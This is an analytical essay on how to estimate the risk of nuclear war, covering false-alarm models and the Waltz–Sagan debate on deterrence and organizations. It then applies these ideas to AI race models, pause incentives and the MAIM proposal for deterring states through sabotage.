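The risk was not constant, since October 1962 was more dangerous than October 1995. Allowing for this makes the record even less reassuring about the worst moments. Kennedy put the chance of disaster in the missile crisis at up to one in two. Even if it was that high, the other 76 years could each have carried a risk of about 3% and the record would still just pass the test. The years are not independent either, because a crisis can last for months and governments may learn from one scare before the next. Applying the result to the future also requires assuming that today's weapons, leaders and rivalries resemble those of the past. Pelopidas's worry applies here too, because if a nuclear war would have killed everyone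 who might do this calculation, only worlds lucky enough to avoid one would contain people doing it.

### From false alarms to a yearly risk

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler tried to do better by breaking one kind of nuclear war into steps. They looked only at inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, which they defined as a case in which one country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and fires in what it believes is retaliation. For each route to such a war, the yearly rate is

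rate of false alarms × chance that an alarm reaches the leader × chance that the leader launches

The model adds up the rates for all the routes. The data on alarms came from the United States between 1977 and 1983, when NORAD held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year. It held two threat assessment conferences in each of three of those years and none in the other four.

The risk of a launch in calm times can be estimated from the rate of threat assessment conferences. There were six in seven years, or about 0.86 a year. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the Soviet and Russian system worked in much the same way, which gives about 1.7 a year for both countries. If, for illustration, 1 in 50 of these reached the leader and 1 in 3 of those ended in a launch, the risk would be 1.7 × 0.02 × 0.33, or about 1.1% a year.

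The route through a crisis is different because minor alarms become dangerous. The model's most likely rate is one crisis every 50 years, lasting between 13 and 30 days. At the average American rate of 143 first-stage alarms a year, each country would have about eight of them in a three-week crisis. In peacetime, operators would normally explain them and go back to work. In a crisis, the model counts an alarm as a serious sign of attack if nobody has explained it by the time the leader must decide. When explanations take y minutes on average and the leader has w minutes, the share of alarms still unexplained is

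e^(−w/y)

Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* assumed that explaining a false alarm takes about 3.5 minutes on average. If the alarm seemed to show land-based missiles heading for Russia, there might be 16 minutes to explain it in a crisis, and only about 1% of such alarms would still be unexplained when time ran out. If it seemed to show missiles from a nearby submarine, their best guess was that there would be close to no time, so almost all such alarms would remain unexplained.

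They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input from the range they considered possible. They also ran a version in which leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times.

| Assumption | Mean annual risk | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false alarm could cause a launch at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Only during a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The top of the first range is 350 times the bottom, and the top of the second is 5,000 times the bottom. More years without war have since made the high end less plausible. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the systems they modeled had been in place since 1975. They applied the no-war test to the 37 years up to 2012 and got a limit of 8%. For the 51 years up to 2026, the limit is 5.7%.

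The weakest number in the model is the chance that a leader would launch. Barrett and colleagues began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the n occasions when a leader could have launched but didn't. This gives an average probability of 1/(n + 2). They had one such case in calm times, the Norwegian rocket, which made the average chance of a launch one in three, and none in a crisis, which made it one in two. Someone who thinks leaders are extremely reluctant to start a nuclear war based on a radar report will find both figures far too high, and nothing in the model disproves that view.

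Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that their methods probably overestimate some inputs, and they advised readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to particular values. The model also leaves out many ways a war could begin. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* includes training exercises among the events a country might misread, so an exercise like Able Archer could add to the risk.

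The model's comparisons are more trustworthy than its totals. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other was doing so, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. A wrong guess about how readily leaders launch would affect both figures in much the same way, so the extra minutes that distance gives leaders would still lower the risk.

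### Near-accidents that nobody has counted

All of these arguments rely on incidents that are public. NORAD has not released its false alarm rates since the mid-1980s, so the 2013 model relied on figures that were three decades old. The Soviet submarine commanders tried to suppress the story of B-59 for almost 40 years and did not mention it in their draft report of December 1962. The National Security Archive took 12 years to obtain the advisory board's report on Able Archer. In 2025 the State Department removed 15 pages about the exercise, including Perroots's warning, from an official history it had already published. China, Pakistan and North Korea have disclosed far less than the United States about their own mishaps.

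Hidden near-accidents do not necessarily mean that the true risk is higher than the known cases suggest, because they also ended without a nuclear war. Suppose there have been 10 serious near-accidents since 1949. By the same 1/(n + 2) rule, the chance that the next one leads to war is 1 in 12, and the annual risk is 10/77 × 1/12, or about 1.1%. If historians then find 10 more in the archives, near-accidents are twice as common as we thought, but the chance that each leads to war falls to 1 in 22. The annual risk is now 20/77 × 1/22, or about 1.2%.

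That calculation treats all near-accidents as equally dangerous. Secrecy would matter much more if officials hid the worst ones. They have good reason to, because a false alarm caught in two minutes reflects fairly well on a headquarters, while a captain who panicked and called for his nuclear torpedo embarrasses the whole navy.

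## How do deterrence theorists answer?

Armed forces have repeatedly mishandled nuclear weapons, yet no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. Waltz put more weight on the absence of war. In 1981 he found it odd that people could look back on a peaceful nuclear past and still expect disaster, and he thought the gradual spread of nuclear weapons was "more to be welcomed than feared." Sagan replied in 1994 with predictions from organization theory, and their exchange became a book that went through three editions.

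Waltz and Sagan agreed that deterrence between two countries is stable only if it meets three requirements. Neither country may start a preventive war while the other is still building its arsenal, both need forces that can survive a first strike, and nobody may set off a weapon by accident or without authority. Waltz expected new nuclear states to meet these requirements because it was obviously in their interest. Sagan thought Waltz was confusing what rational states should do with what real ones will do.

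### Generals who wanted to fight early

A country starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. Waltz thought such a war unlikely at every stage of a rival's nuclear program. Before the rival has a bomb, it cannot retaliate with one, but it can rebuild whatever the attacker destroys, so the attacker would have to keep striking or occupy the country. Once the rival has even a crude bomb, the attacker risks severe retaliation.

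Sagan expected military officers to be more likely than civilians to believe that war is coming eventually, and therefore to prefer fighting while they are ahead. He also expected them to favor offensive plans, which force the enemy to react, and to regard governing the defeated country as the politicians' job.

American officers did argue this way. In 1950 Major General Orvil Anderson told a reporter that he could break up the Soviet Union's atomic bomb sites in a week, and that he thought he could explain to Christ "that I had saved civilization." President Harry Truman fired him. In August 1953 the Air Force chief of staff, General Nathan Twining, warned his fellow chiefs that waiting would leave America's survival to "a small group of proven barbarians." President Eisenhower rejected the idea, and asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left starvation and disaster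 from the Elbe to Vladivostok. A decade later the Joint Chiefs considered an attack on China's nuclear sites feasible, but senior State Department officials opposed one.

Sagan acknowledged that none of this proves the United States nearly attacked. Civilians rejected an attack each time, so Waltz's prediction held. But fear of retaliation was only part of their reason. Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators, and his advisers warned that it would disgust many Americans and alienate allies. A government that cared less about morality, public opinion or its allies might have decided differently.

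India and Pakistan had a closer call. In late 1986 India began Brasstacks, a military exercise with about 250,000 troops and 1,500 tanks in Rajasthan, which borders Pakistan. Pakistan put its forces on alert, and the two governments needed emergency diplomacy to defuse the crisis. Devin Hagerty, who studied the crisis in detail, considered it a misunderstanding. *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* (Sagan 2001) argued that the Indian army chief, General Krishnaswami Sundarji, had designed the exercise to provoke Pakistan and give India an excuse to destroy Pakistan's nuclear program. Another Indian general, P. N. Hoon, later wrote that Brasstacks was a plan for war and that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi had not known this. In January 1987 Gandhi himself considered an attack. Sundarji said that India's cities could be protected from retaliation but could not say how, and a defense official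 talked Gandhi out of attacking.

If Hoon was right, what "India" intended can't explain the crisis. But the case is also a problem for Sagan. He expected civilian control to restrain the generals, and India's civilians had unusually strict control over its armed forces.

### Can a small country hide its bombs?

Waltz thought survivable forces were easy to build because nuclear weapons are fairly small and light, a country can hide or move them, and only a few need to survive an attack. Suppose a country has 20 hidden warheads and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker destroys all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. That leaves a 64% chance that at least one survives. In the earlier example, a 1% risk of retaliation was enough to deter.

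Sagan's evidence undermines the assumption of independence. Organizations do things the same way at every site, so an enemy who learns to recognize one can often find the others. Soviet engineers built roads with unusually wide curves so that trucks could deliver long missiles to their silos, and American analysts looked for the curves. Pakistani road crews later gave away missile garages at Sargodha in the same way. The Soviet navy sent unencrypted messages about its missile submarines through a cable under the Sea of Okhotsk, and put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there. An American submarine found the cable and tapped it, and for a time American submarines could follow the Soviet ones on patrol.

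He also expected armed forces to neglect survivability because they would rather buy weapons than shelters. The US Navy's leaders resisted the Polaris missile, partly because submariners thought their job was to sink ships. In 1956 General Curtis LeMay, the head of SAC, ranked the intercontinental missile sixth among the Air Force's priorities, behind four aircraft and a cruise missile. China tested a bomb in 1964 but did not have a secure retaliatory force until the early 1980s.

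Waltz had dismissed the superpowers' enormous arsenals as the product of "decades of fuzzy thinking." Sagan asked why such thinking could make a state build too many weapons but never make it protect them badly, and Waltz has no good answer. He is on firmer ground with the Chinese case, since nobody attacked China while its forces were vulnerable. An attacker has to find all the weapons and be sure that it has done so. In *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (Narang and Sagan 2022), Christopher Clary points out that UN inspectors found 21 nuclear facilities in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. American planners had identified only eight of them by the end of the fighting, despite months of close surveillance.

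### Crude weapons and short distances

Waltz observed that every nuclear country started out with crude weapons, and that the United States, the Soviet Union and China all kept control of theirs while relations among them were at their worst. He asked why new nuclear states should find this harder.

Sagan thought they would, for several reasons. Poor countries may not be able to afford safe designs. One inspector who had studied Iraq's bomb design said it could go off if a rifle bullet hit it. Secret programs escape outside scrutiny. And neighboring countries get only a few minutes' warning of an attack, whereas the superpowers had hours when they relied on bombers.

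Leaders who fear a decapitating attack may also authorize subordinates in advance to use their weapons. During the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's officers had orders to launch chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed that nuclear weapons had hit Baghdad. Losing all contact with the city could have convinced them. On January 28, 1991, American bombs blew up an ammunition bunker near Basra in an explosion so large that Soviet and Israeli officials contacted Washington to ask about it.

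In May 1998, just before Pakistan's first nuclear tests, intelligence officers told Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif that Indian and Israeli aircraft were about to attack the test site. They may have misidentified a stray fighter or, according to other reports, a cargo plane carrying the Israeli prime minister's armored Cadillacs. Or they may have invented the threat to push Sharif into testing. Sagan found each explanation worrying, but the episode gives little support to a theory that fits all of them. His example from January 2001 shows carelessness more clearly. The manager of an Indian missile factory accidentally touched the start button during an official inspection, and the missile, which had a live conventional warhead, killed the official responsible for its quality control.

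None of these events set off a nuclear weapon. India, and probably Pakistan, also kept warheads separate from missiles in peacetime, as a cautious state would. But the two countries have both openly had nuclear weapons only since 1998. By the test applied earlier to the superpowers, 28 years without a nuclear war between India and Pakistan rule out a constant risk above about 10% a year, but not a lower one.

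### A war that was supposed to be impossible

Hagerty concluded in 1998 that nuclear states do not fight each other, and that no law in international relations was more ironclad. The following spring, Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, notes that at least 1,000 people died in the fighting, which makes it a war by political scientists' usual definition.

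The Pakistani army had planned the surprise carefully but paid little attention to how India and the rest of the world would react. Sharif apparently approved the plan, but the army may not have explained its full extent to him. As the fighting went on, army leaders insisted there was no chance of a full-scale war, while Sharif said he was trying to avoid a nuclear one. The government claimed that the fighters were Kashmiri rebels, but some carried Pakistani military identity cards.

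Deterrence theorists had already described part of what happened at Kargil. Glenn Snyder's "stability-instability paradox" holds that when neither side expects the other to risk nuclear war, both may feel freer to start smaller fights. After Kargil, Waltz revised his position, accepting that nuclear states can fight limited wars but arguing that the weapons keep those wars limited. The evidence fits his argument, since India's forces stayed on their own side of the Line of Control and Pakistan withdrew in July.

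Sagan was more worried about the lessons each side drew. India's government believed that its threats to escalate had made Pakistan retreat, while Pakistan's new military rulers said that Sharif had lost his nerve. Each could therefore expect the other to back down next time.

### Does it matter how leaders decide?

While Waltz defended particular predictions, Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal defended rational models in general, mainly against the psychological critics. In *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (1989), they argued that leaders need not calculate costs and benefits, as long as they behave as if they did. (The two could not agree on whether leaders usually do calculate.) They cited the economist Milton Friedman, who compared people in economic models to an expert billiards player. The player makes his shots as if he had solved the equations, even if he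 knows no mathematics.

Achen and Snidal also objected that the critics studied mostly crises. A crisis starts with a challenge, so a historian who looks only at crises misses every threat that prevented one. Fearon (2002) showed that, among crises, the most believable threats may even have the worst record. A government that challenges a rival it expects to fight probably wants the prize very badly, so another threat is unlikely to stop it. But Achen and Snidal still thought case studies could help build theories, as George and Smoke (1989) noted in *Deterrence and Foreign Policy*.

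This is a strong reply to critics who found that leaders reason badly, but it works less well against Sagan, who criticizes what organizations do. When officers at Malmstrom rigged their missiles so they could launch them on their own, the United States did not behave as if a single rational actor controlled its weapons. Like the earlier inequality, Achen and Snidal's theory covers only attacks that a government chooses.

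Friedman's argument also needs a reason why behavior should fit the model. Billiards players fit it because they practice, and firms fit it because those that keep losing money close. Waltz had argued similarly in an earlier book that other states will imitate those that do well or "fall by the wayside." Sagan was willing to accept this, but pointed out that falling by the wayside here means using nuclear weapons. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, rejects the comparison with markets because the most powerful states shape the international system more than it shapes them.

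Knopf thinks the two theories are less opposed than Waltz and Sagan made them sound. Rational deterrence theory may explain most cases, while organization theory explains some of the exceptions. Academics usually favor the theory with more correct predictions, which would be Waltz's. But Knopf quotes Feaver's observation that a theory of nuclear peace that was right 99.5% of the time would rank among the best in social science and still leave a serious danger.

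### Danger as a tool

Schelling had an answer decades before Sagan's book. He was trying to solve the problem shown by the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. *Perfect Deterrence Theory* ranks the outcomes for each player from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | The other side holds back | The other side presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | 2 |
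| You press ahead | 4 | 1 |

If both sides hold back, each can do better by pressing ahead, so peace should not last between two rational players. Now suppose that pressing ahead might start a war by accident, with probability q, even if the other side holds back. To put numbers on this, treat the rankings as amounts but let war cost 1,000. Pressing ahead is then worth

4(1 − q) − 1,000q

which is less than 3 when q is above about 0.1%. A very small danger that nobody controls is enough to make both sides hold back.

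Schelling described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper the further one goes, where a person can stand but might slip. In a "threat that leaves something to chance", a government can frighten its rival by moving a little way down the slope.

So deterrence theorists do take into account that events can get out of hand. Waltz relied on this possibility too, when he wrote that anyone can see the catastrophe that lurks "if events spiral out of control." But a risk deters a rival only if the rival believes in it, while the chance of war depends on the actual size of the risk. The rigged missiles at Malmstrom could not have deterred Khrushchev, because he did not know about them. Kennedy did not know either, so he could not have made them safe as a concession. Hidden dangers like this one raise the chance of war without deterring anyone. Schelling's theory therefore accounts for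 the general point that leaders may lose control, but it does not answer the more damaging objection that they may not know how much control they have already lost.

### If an accident is only a matter of time

The historian Campbell Craig argued in 2012 that Sagan's findings were more radical than Sagan realized. Craig accepted that leaders fear nuclear war and that deterrence works on them. But he reasoned that if any organization can have a catastrophic accident, a world of rival nuclear states will eventually have one during a crisis, however sensible its leaders are. A long period of calm would not solve the problem, because governments would lose interest in paying for safety.

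Sagan wanted nuclear states to improve their command systems and other states not to acquire nuclear weapons. Craig thought these aims conflicted. A government that spends billions modernizing its arsenal shows that it intends to keep its weapons, although the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the nuclear powers to work toward disarmament. Other countries will then see less reason to forgo nuclear weapons themselves. Sagan had rejected abolition because a state could secretly rearm. Craig replied that only a world government could prevent this, and that Sagan's moderate reforms made such a government harder to imagine.

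The claim that an accident must eventually cause a war depends on the risk staying above some minimum. At a constant 1% a year, war is certain in the long run. But if the annual risk starts at 1% and halves every decade, the chance that a war ever happens is only about 18%. Nobody knows whether safety can keep improving like that, and the learning failures Sagan found suggest that it may not. Still, some of his proposals, such as storing warheads away from missiles, reduce the danger without signaling that a country plans to keep its weapons forever. A world government would also have organizations, so if it needed nuclear weapons to enforce its rules, Sagan's argument would apply to it as well.

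### How ready should the weapons be?

Wohlstetter had already warned, in a passage that Narang and Sagan quote, that dispersing forces and keeping them alert makes a deliberate attack less likely but an unintended war more likely. A simple model with invented numbers shows how this concern fits with Sagan's and Waltz's views.

Let a be the readiness of a country's forces, from 0 (every warhead in storage) to 1 (everything ready to launch within minutes). Let d be the yearly risk of a deliberate attack if the forces are completely unready, and k the yearly risk of an accidental war if they are fully ready. Suppose the total risk is

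R = d(1 − a)² + ka²

The squares mean that the first steps toward readiness do the most to discourage an attack, while the last steps add the most accident risk. The total is lowest where a small change in a makes no difference:

−2d(1 − a) + 2ka = 0

a = d/(d + k)

With d = 0.02 and k = 0.01, the best level of readiness is two-thirds.

| Readiness | Risk of deliberate attack | Risk of accidental war | Total yearly risk |
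|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 0% | 2.00% |
| 1/3 | 0.89% | 0.11% | 1.00% |
| 2/3 | 0.22% | 0.44% | 0.67% |
| 1 | 0% | 1.00% | 1.00% |

A strategist who ignores accidents sets k to zero, recommends full readiness and believes the risk is zero, when on these numbers it is 1% a year. Someone who thought only about accidents would leave everything in storage and run a risk of 2%.

Waltz fits neither description, because he thought a few hidden weapons would deter almost anyone. This implies that d is small even when forces are not very ready. If d is 0.001 and k is still 0.01, the best readiness is only 1/11, and full readiness is eleven times as dangerous as that. So the more one trusts Waltz about deterrence, the stronger the case for Sagan's advice to store weapons in pieces.

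The model leaves out how a rival reacts. In a spiral of alerts like the one Bracken described, d would increase along with a. The model also treats k as fixed, although engineers can lower it with better locks or separate test equipment.

### What smaller nuclear powers add

Most of the evidence in this debate comes from two very large arsenals. Narang and Sagan argue that theories based on them may not apply to India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have fewer weapons and, in some cases, unstable politics or a dictator whom nobody can overrule. In 2019 India became the first nuclear power to bomb another's undisputed territory. In May 2025 India and Pakistan exchanged missile and drone strikes. Both episodes stayed limited, as Waltz would have predicted, but Narang and Sagan had already attributed the earlier escapes largely to luck.

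Small arsenals also make low readiness harder to maintain. Satellites and accurate missiles are making weapons easier to find and destroy. Clary expects threatened countries to respond by spreading warheads over more sites, keeping them readier in peacetime and moving them around by road in a crisis. Some might adopt launch on warning. These steps make it harder to destroy an arsenal in a single attack, but most of them also make accidents or theft more likely. Clary doubts that a leader would ever trust intelligence enough to attempt such an attack. If he is right, these countries may increase their risk of accidents to guard against an unlikely attack.

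Giles Arceneaux and Feaver classify command systems by when a government gives military crews the ability to launch, which it must do at some point if it wants to use its weapons at all. British submarine crews have this ability even in peacetime. Their missiles have no technical lock, and the crews carry a sealed letter from the prime minister in case London is destroyed. Britain kept this arrangement after the Soviet Union collapsed. Arceneaux and Feaver think the armed forces' long influence over nuclear policy explains this better than any outside threat does. One could reply that a submarine cut off from London needs the same authority whoever the enemy is.

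Other governments keep tight control of their weapons in peacetime and plan to hand them over to the military early in a crisis. Arceneaux and Feaver call this conditional control, and they think it has dangers of its own. The rival may see crews assembling weapons and expect an attack. Officers gain influence just when politicians may be trying to calm the crisis, and everyone is working with confused information. A country could store its warheads safely for decades and still learn very little about how its forces would behave in a crisis.

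## Where does AI strategy treat states and labs as single actors?

Researchers who model the race to build advanced AI usually start, as Schelling did, with two players who each choose whatever they expect to serve them best. The players may be the United States and China, or two rival AI labs (the companies and institutes that develop the most capable models). They compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most mental work as well as people can, or superintelligence, which would be far better at it. The winner might gain overwhelming power or lose control of the system, with catastrophic results for everyone.

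### A disaster that cancels out

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that rational players will not slow down even if the possible disaster is severe. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy AGI while its value changes over time. The first to deploy gets nearly the whole prize, but both suffer the same loss if the system escapes control.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Suppose the prize is worth 10, a disaster costs each player 100, and deployment has an even chance of causing one. A player who deploys first can expect

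0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45

A player who lets the rival deploy first can expect

0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 100 = −50

Both would be better off if neither deployed, which is worth 0. But a player who is sure the rival is about to deploy does better by going first. The harm from a disaster does not affect this choice because it is the same whichever player deploys. Tan calls this the cancellation effect, and calls the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In the example, deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is greater than the harm from a disaster. A worse disaster therefore enlarges the region without deterring either player. Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm or having the winner share the prize.

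Tan refers to firms in some passages and nations in others, as if the same reasoning applied to both. The result depends on each player being certain that the other will deploy, which is less plausible when the players are collections of organizations. If there is a 20% chance that the rival's safety staff, board or government will stop its project for good, waiting is worth 0.8 × −50, or −40. That is better than −45, and the size of the disaster matters again.

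The rival might also be a country with five labs, any of which can deploy on its own. If each has a 50% chance of deploying, the chance that at least one does is about 97%, and waiting is worth about −48. Dividing a player into organizations can therefore slow the race if each one can block a deployment, or speed it up if each one can start one.

### When a pause pays

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result by letting each side's caution reduce the danger. In its model, two states each choose to pause or race. Pausing makes a state's own project slower but completely safe, while racing carries a 15% risk of disaster if that state wins. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if the other state wins safely, and −C in a disaster. W runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the winner's advantage hurts the loser.

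Let s be the chance that a racing winner avoids disaster (0.85), p the rival's chance of winning if both states do the same thing, and B the boost a state gets from racing. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × p − 1

and prefers to pause even against a racing rival when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × p − 1

For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with B at 1.5 (one of the paper's settings), both race if C is below about 1.6 and both pause if it is above about 8.9. Between those thresholds, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause too. When one state is well ahead, it can pause while the laggard races, as happens when C is 2 and the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning.

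The table shows what one of two evenly matched states can expect when C is 4.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You pause | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| You race | 0.20 | −0.18 |

Pausing is the better choice if the rival has at least a 31% chance of pausing too. Suppose the rival is a single actor with a 75% chance of keeping its word. The state should then pause. Now suppose the rival is a country with five labs, each with an independent 75% chance of obeying its government. The chance that all five obey is only 24%, so the state should race. (This treats one disobedient lab as if the whole country were racing, which exaggerates the threat from a small one.)

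Roussel and colleagues list treating nations as rational actors among their model's limitations, and mention that the American election cycle rewards short-term decisions. They also argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. Their evidence includes open letters by researchers, new government safety institutes, and a finding that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump as declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Roussel and colleagues' model needs one value of C for the whole United States, and it could predict a pause or a race depending on whose value an analyst uses.

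### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposed a deterrence regime for AI in March 2025. Its authors were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that a country about to build superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival whether it kept control of the system or lost it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project first, and since every country could expect this, none would dare to bid for dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War.

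The sabotage might begin with covert operations that spoil training runs, the long computations that produce a model. It could escalate to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centers. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered critics and made the proposal's aims more modest. They hope to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until countries can verify what their rivals are doing. Their main red line is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement, though they think a red line can deter without being precise. They also stress that MAIM threatens pre-emption, unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation.

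This difference makes MAIM more dependent on organizations than nuclear deterrence is. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected that a country that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well keep going and hope to succeed. In the inequality for deterrence, a 1% risk of nuclear retaliation was enough to deter a country with 10 to gain and 1,000 to lose. If the prize is still 10 but the only punishment is losing a project that cost 1, the risk has to be 10/11, or about 91%.

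Waltz could therefore tolerate a badly run nuclear command system, but under MAIM the saboteurs would have to succeed about nine times out of ten. David Abecassis doubts they could. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, sabotage slowed AI development but never stopped it. A government could make the threat more frightening by adding attacks on targets unrelated to AI, but it would then be threatening a wider war.

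Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a country determined to race. The country would have to spend money and time protecting its data centers, and it might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid provoking an attack. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM could slow a rival down, but a weaker argument that it would create a stable balance like the nuclear one, in which neither side has reason to risk retaliation.

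### Who would notice, and who would decide?

In 1949, paper filters on American and British weather planes caught radioactive particles that revealed the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe it. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* uses this example to argue that governments will probably have no comparable way to detect that somebody has built a superintelligence.

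Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centers, but these counts may be poor guides to AI progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because it owed so much to better algorithms. American agencies might also see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and conclude that it was racing ahead. Chinese agencies would have to watch at least a dozen American labs.

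Abecassis adds that even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. Inspections would help, but he finds the argument for them circular, because a government would have to threaten sabotage to get inspections and would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Some critics also doubted that governments would have the foresight to prepare for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology is the "mandate" of intelligence agencies and cyber commands even when little is at stake. This is a good argument, and it relies on Allison's organizational process model rather than the rational one. These agencies will probably prepare for sabotage because that is their routine, whether or not any leader has thought about superintelligence. The same model also gives a reason to worry, because a cyber command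 could have a plan ready before any president had decided when to use it, just as SAC rehearsed launch on warning for years while civilian leaders still hoped that nobody would adopt it.

Hendrycks and Khoja generally write that "states" threaten, signal and escalate. In practice, an intelligence agency might corrupt the training runs, a military cyber unit might attack the power supply, and an air force might bomb the buildings. Somebody would have to authorize each step and keep the steps in order. If leaders feared that a recursion would take only days, they might give commanders permission in advance, as Eisenhower did with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years, which would give leaders time to decide for themselves.

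The victim also has to work out what the sabotage means. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early attacks can tell a rival it has crossed a line, and also that MAIM works even if nobody knows who carried out an attack. Both can be true, but not of the same attack, because the victim of an anonymous attack can't tell whose line it crossed. A data center might also catch fire by accident, or a hacking unit might go further than its government intended. Officials who think of the rival as one actor could misread a ruined training run, as Kennedy's advisers misread the downing of the U-2 over Cuba.

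### An alarm that is usually wrong

Suppose an intelligence agency assesses 1,000 foreign AI projects and 2% of them, or 20, are real bids for dominance. The agency detects 90% of the real ones and wrongly raises the alarm over 5% of the rest. It will correctly identify 18 real bids and accuse 49 harmless projects, so the chance that any given alarm is right is

18/(18 + 49) ≈ 27%

The agency is fairly accurate, but harmless projects are so common that most of its alarms are false. The table shows how the result changes with better information.

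| When the agency raises an alarm | Real bids caught, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source reports a bid | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| One source, with false positives cut to 1% | 18 | 10 | 65% |
| Two independent sources agree | 16 | 2 or 3 | 87% |
| Two sources agree but rely on the same evidence | 18 | 49 | 27% |

A second source is very valuable if it is independent of the first. Two agencies that both rely on the same records of chip purchases are not independent, because an error in those records could mislead both. SAC's telephone lines had a similar weakness, since they all ran through a single relay station in Colorado.

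A rational government might attack even though the alarm is probably false. Let L be the loss from letting a real bid succeed and K the cost of sabotage, including the risk of war. If sabotage always works, attacking is better when the chance that the alarm is right exceeds K/L. If K is a fifth of L, that threshold is 20%, so a 27% chance is enough. A government that followed this rule for every alarm in the first row would attack 49 harmless projects to stop 18 dangerous ones. If sabotage worked only half the time, the threshold would be 40% and the government would wait.

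If officials in a crisis believed, before the alarm, that 20% of the projects were real bids, they would judge the same alarm 82% likely to be right, although the agency's sources had not improved. NORAD's rules for judging a warning had a similar weakness in a crisis.

False alarms about AI could take much longer to identify than false alarms about a nuclear attack. NORAD knew its 1962 warning about Tampa was false once the predicted time of impact had passed. A suspicion about a rival's AI project has no such deadline. Officials would have weeks or months to investigate, compared with minutes for a president facing missiles, but they might never find conclusive evidence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr quotes the warning he and his RAND colleagues gave in 2025 that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

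Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor intelligence makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that governments would be afraid anyway. Their ladder is also a sensible remedy, since a demand for inspections or a minor cyberattack does less harm than an airstrike if the alarm is false. But because these steps do less harm, governments would take them more often and against more projects that are harmless.

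*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, weighs the dangers of MAIM against those of an unrestrained race. They expect MAIM to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what countries can build, and they think it could well end in escalation. But they also think an unrestrained race could lead to war, and that deterrence might at least gain time for safety research.

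### Can a government stop its own labs?

A threat against a country works only if somebody there can comply with it. Hendrycks and Khoja report that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, which MAIM is supposed to prevent. So China would be threatening the American government over the business plans of private companies. These companies could approach the red line in many small steps, none of which clearly crossed it. Abecassis suggests that a government might also leave its companies alone for fear of spoiling its chance to win.

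In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney is unusually open about treating the United States and China as "unified actors making coherent decisions," an assumption he considers somewhat accurate for China and less so for the United States. He defends it by arguing that the American government would take a more active role if China began sabotaging American projects. That seems likely, but it means the United States would start to behave like a single actor only after deterrence had failed.

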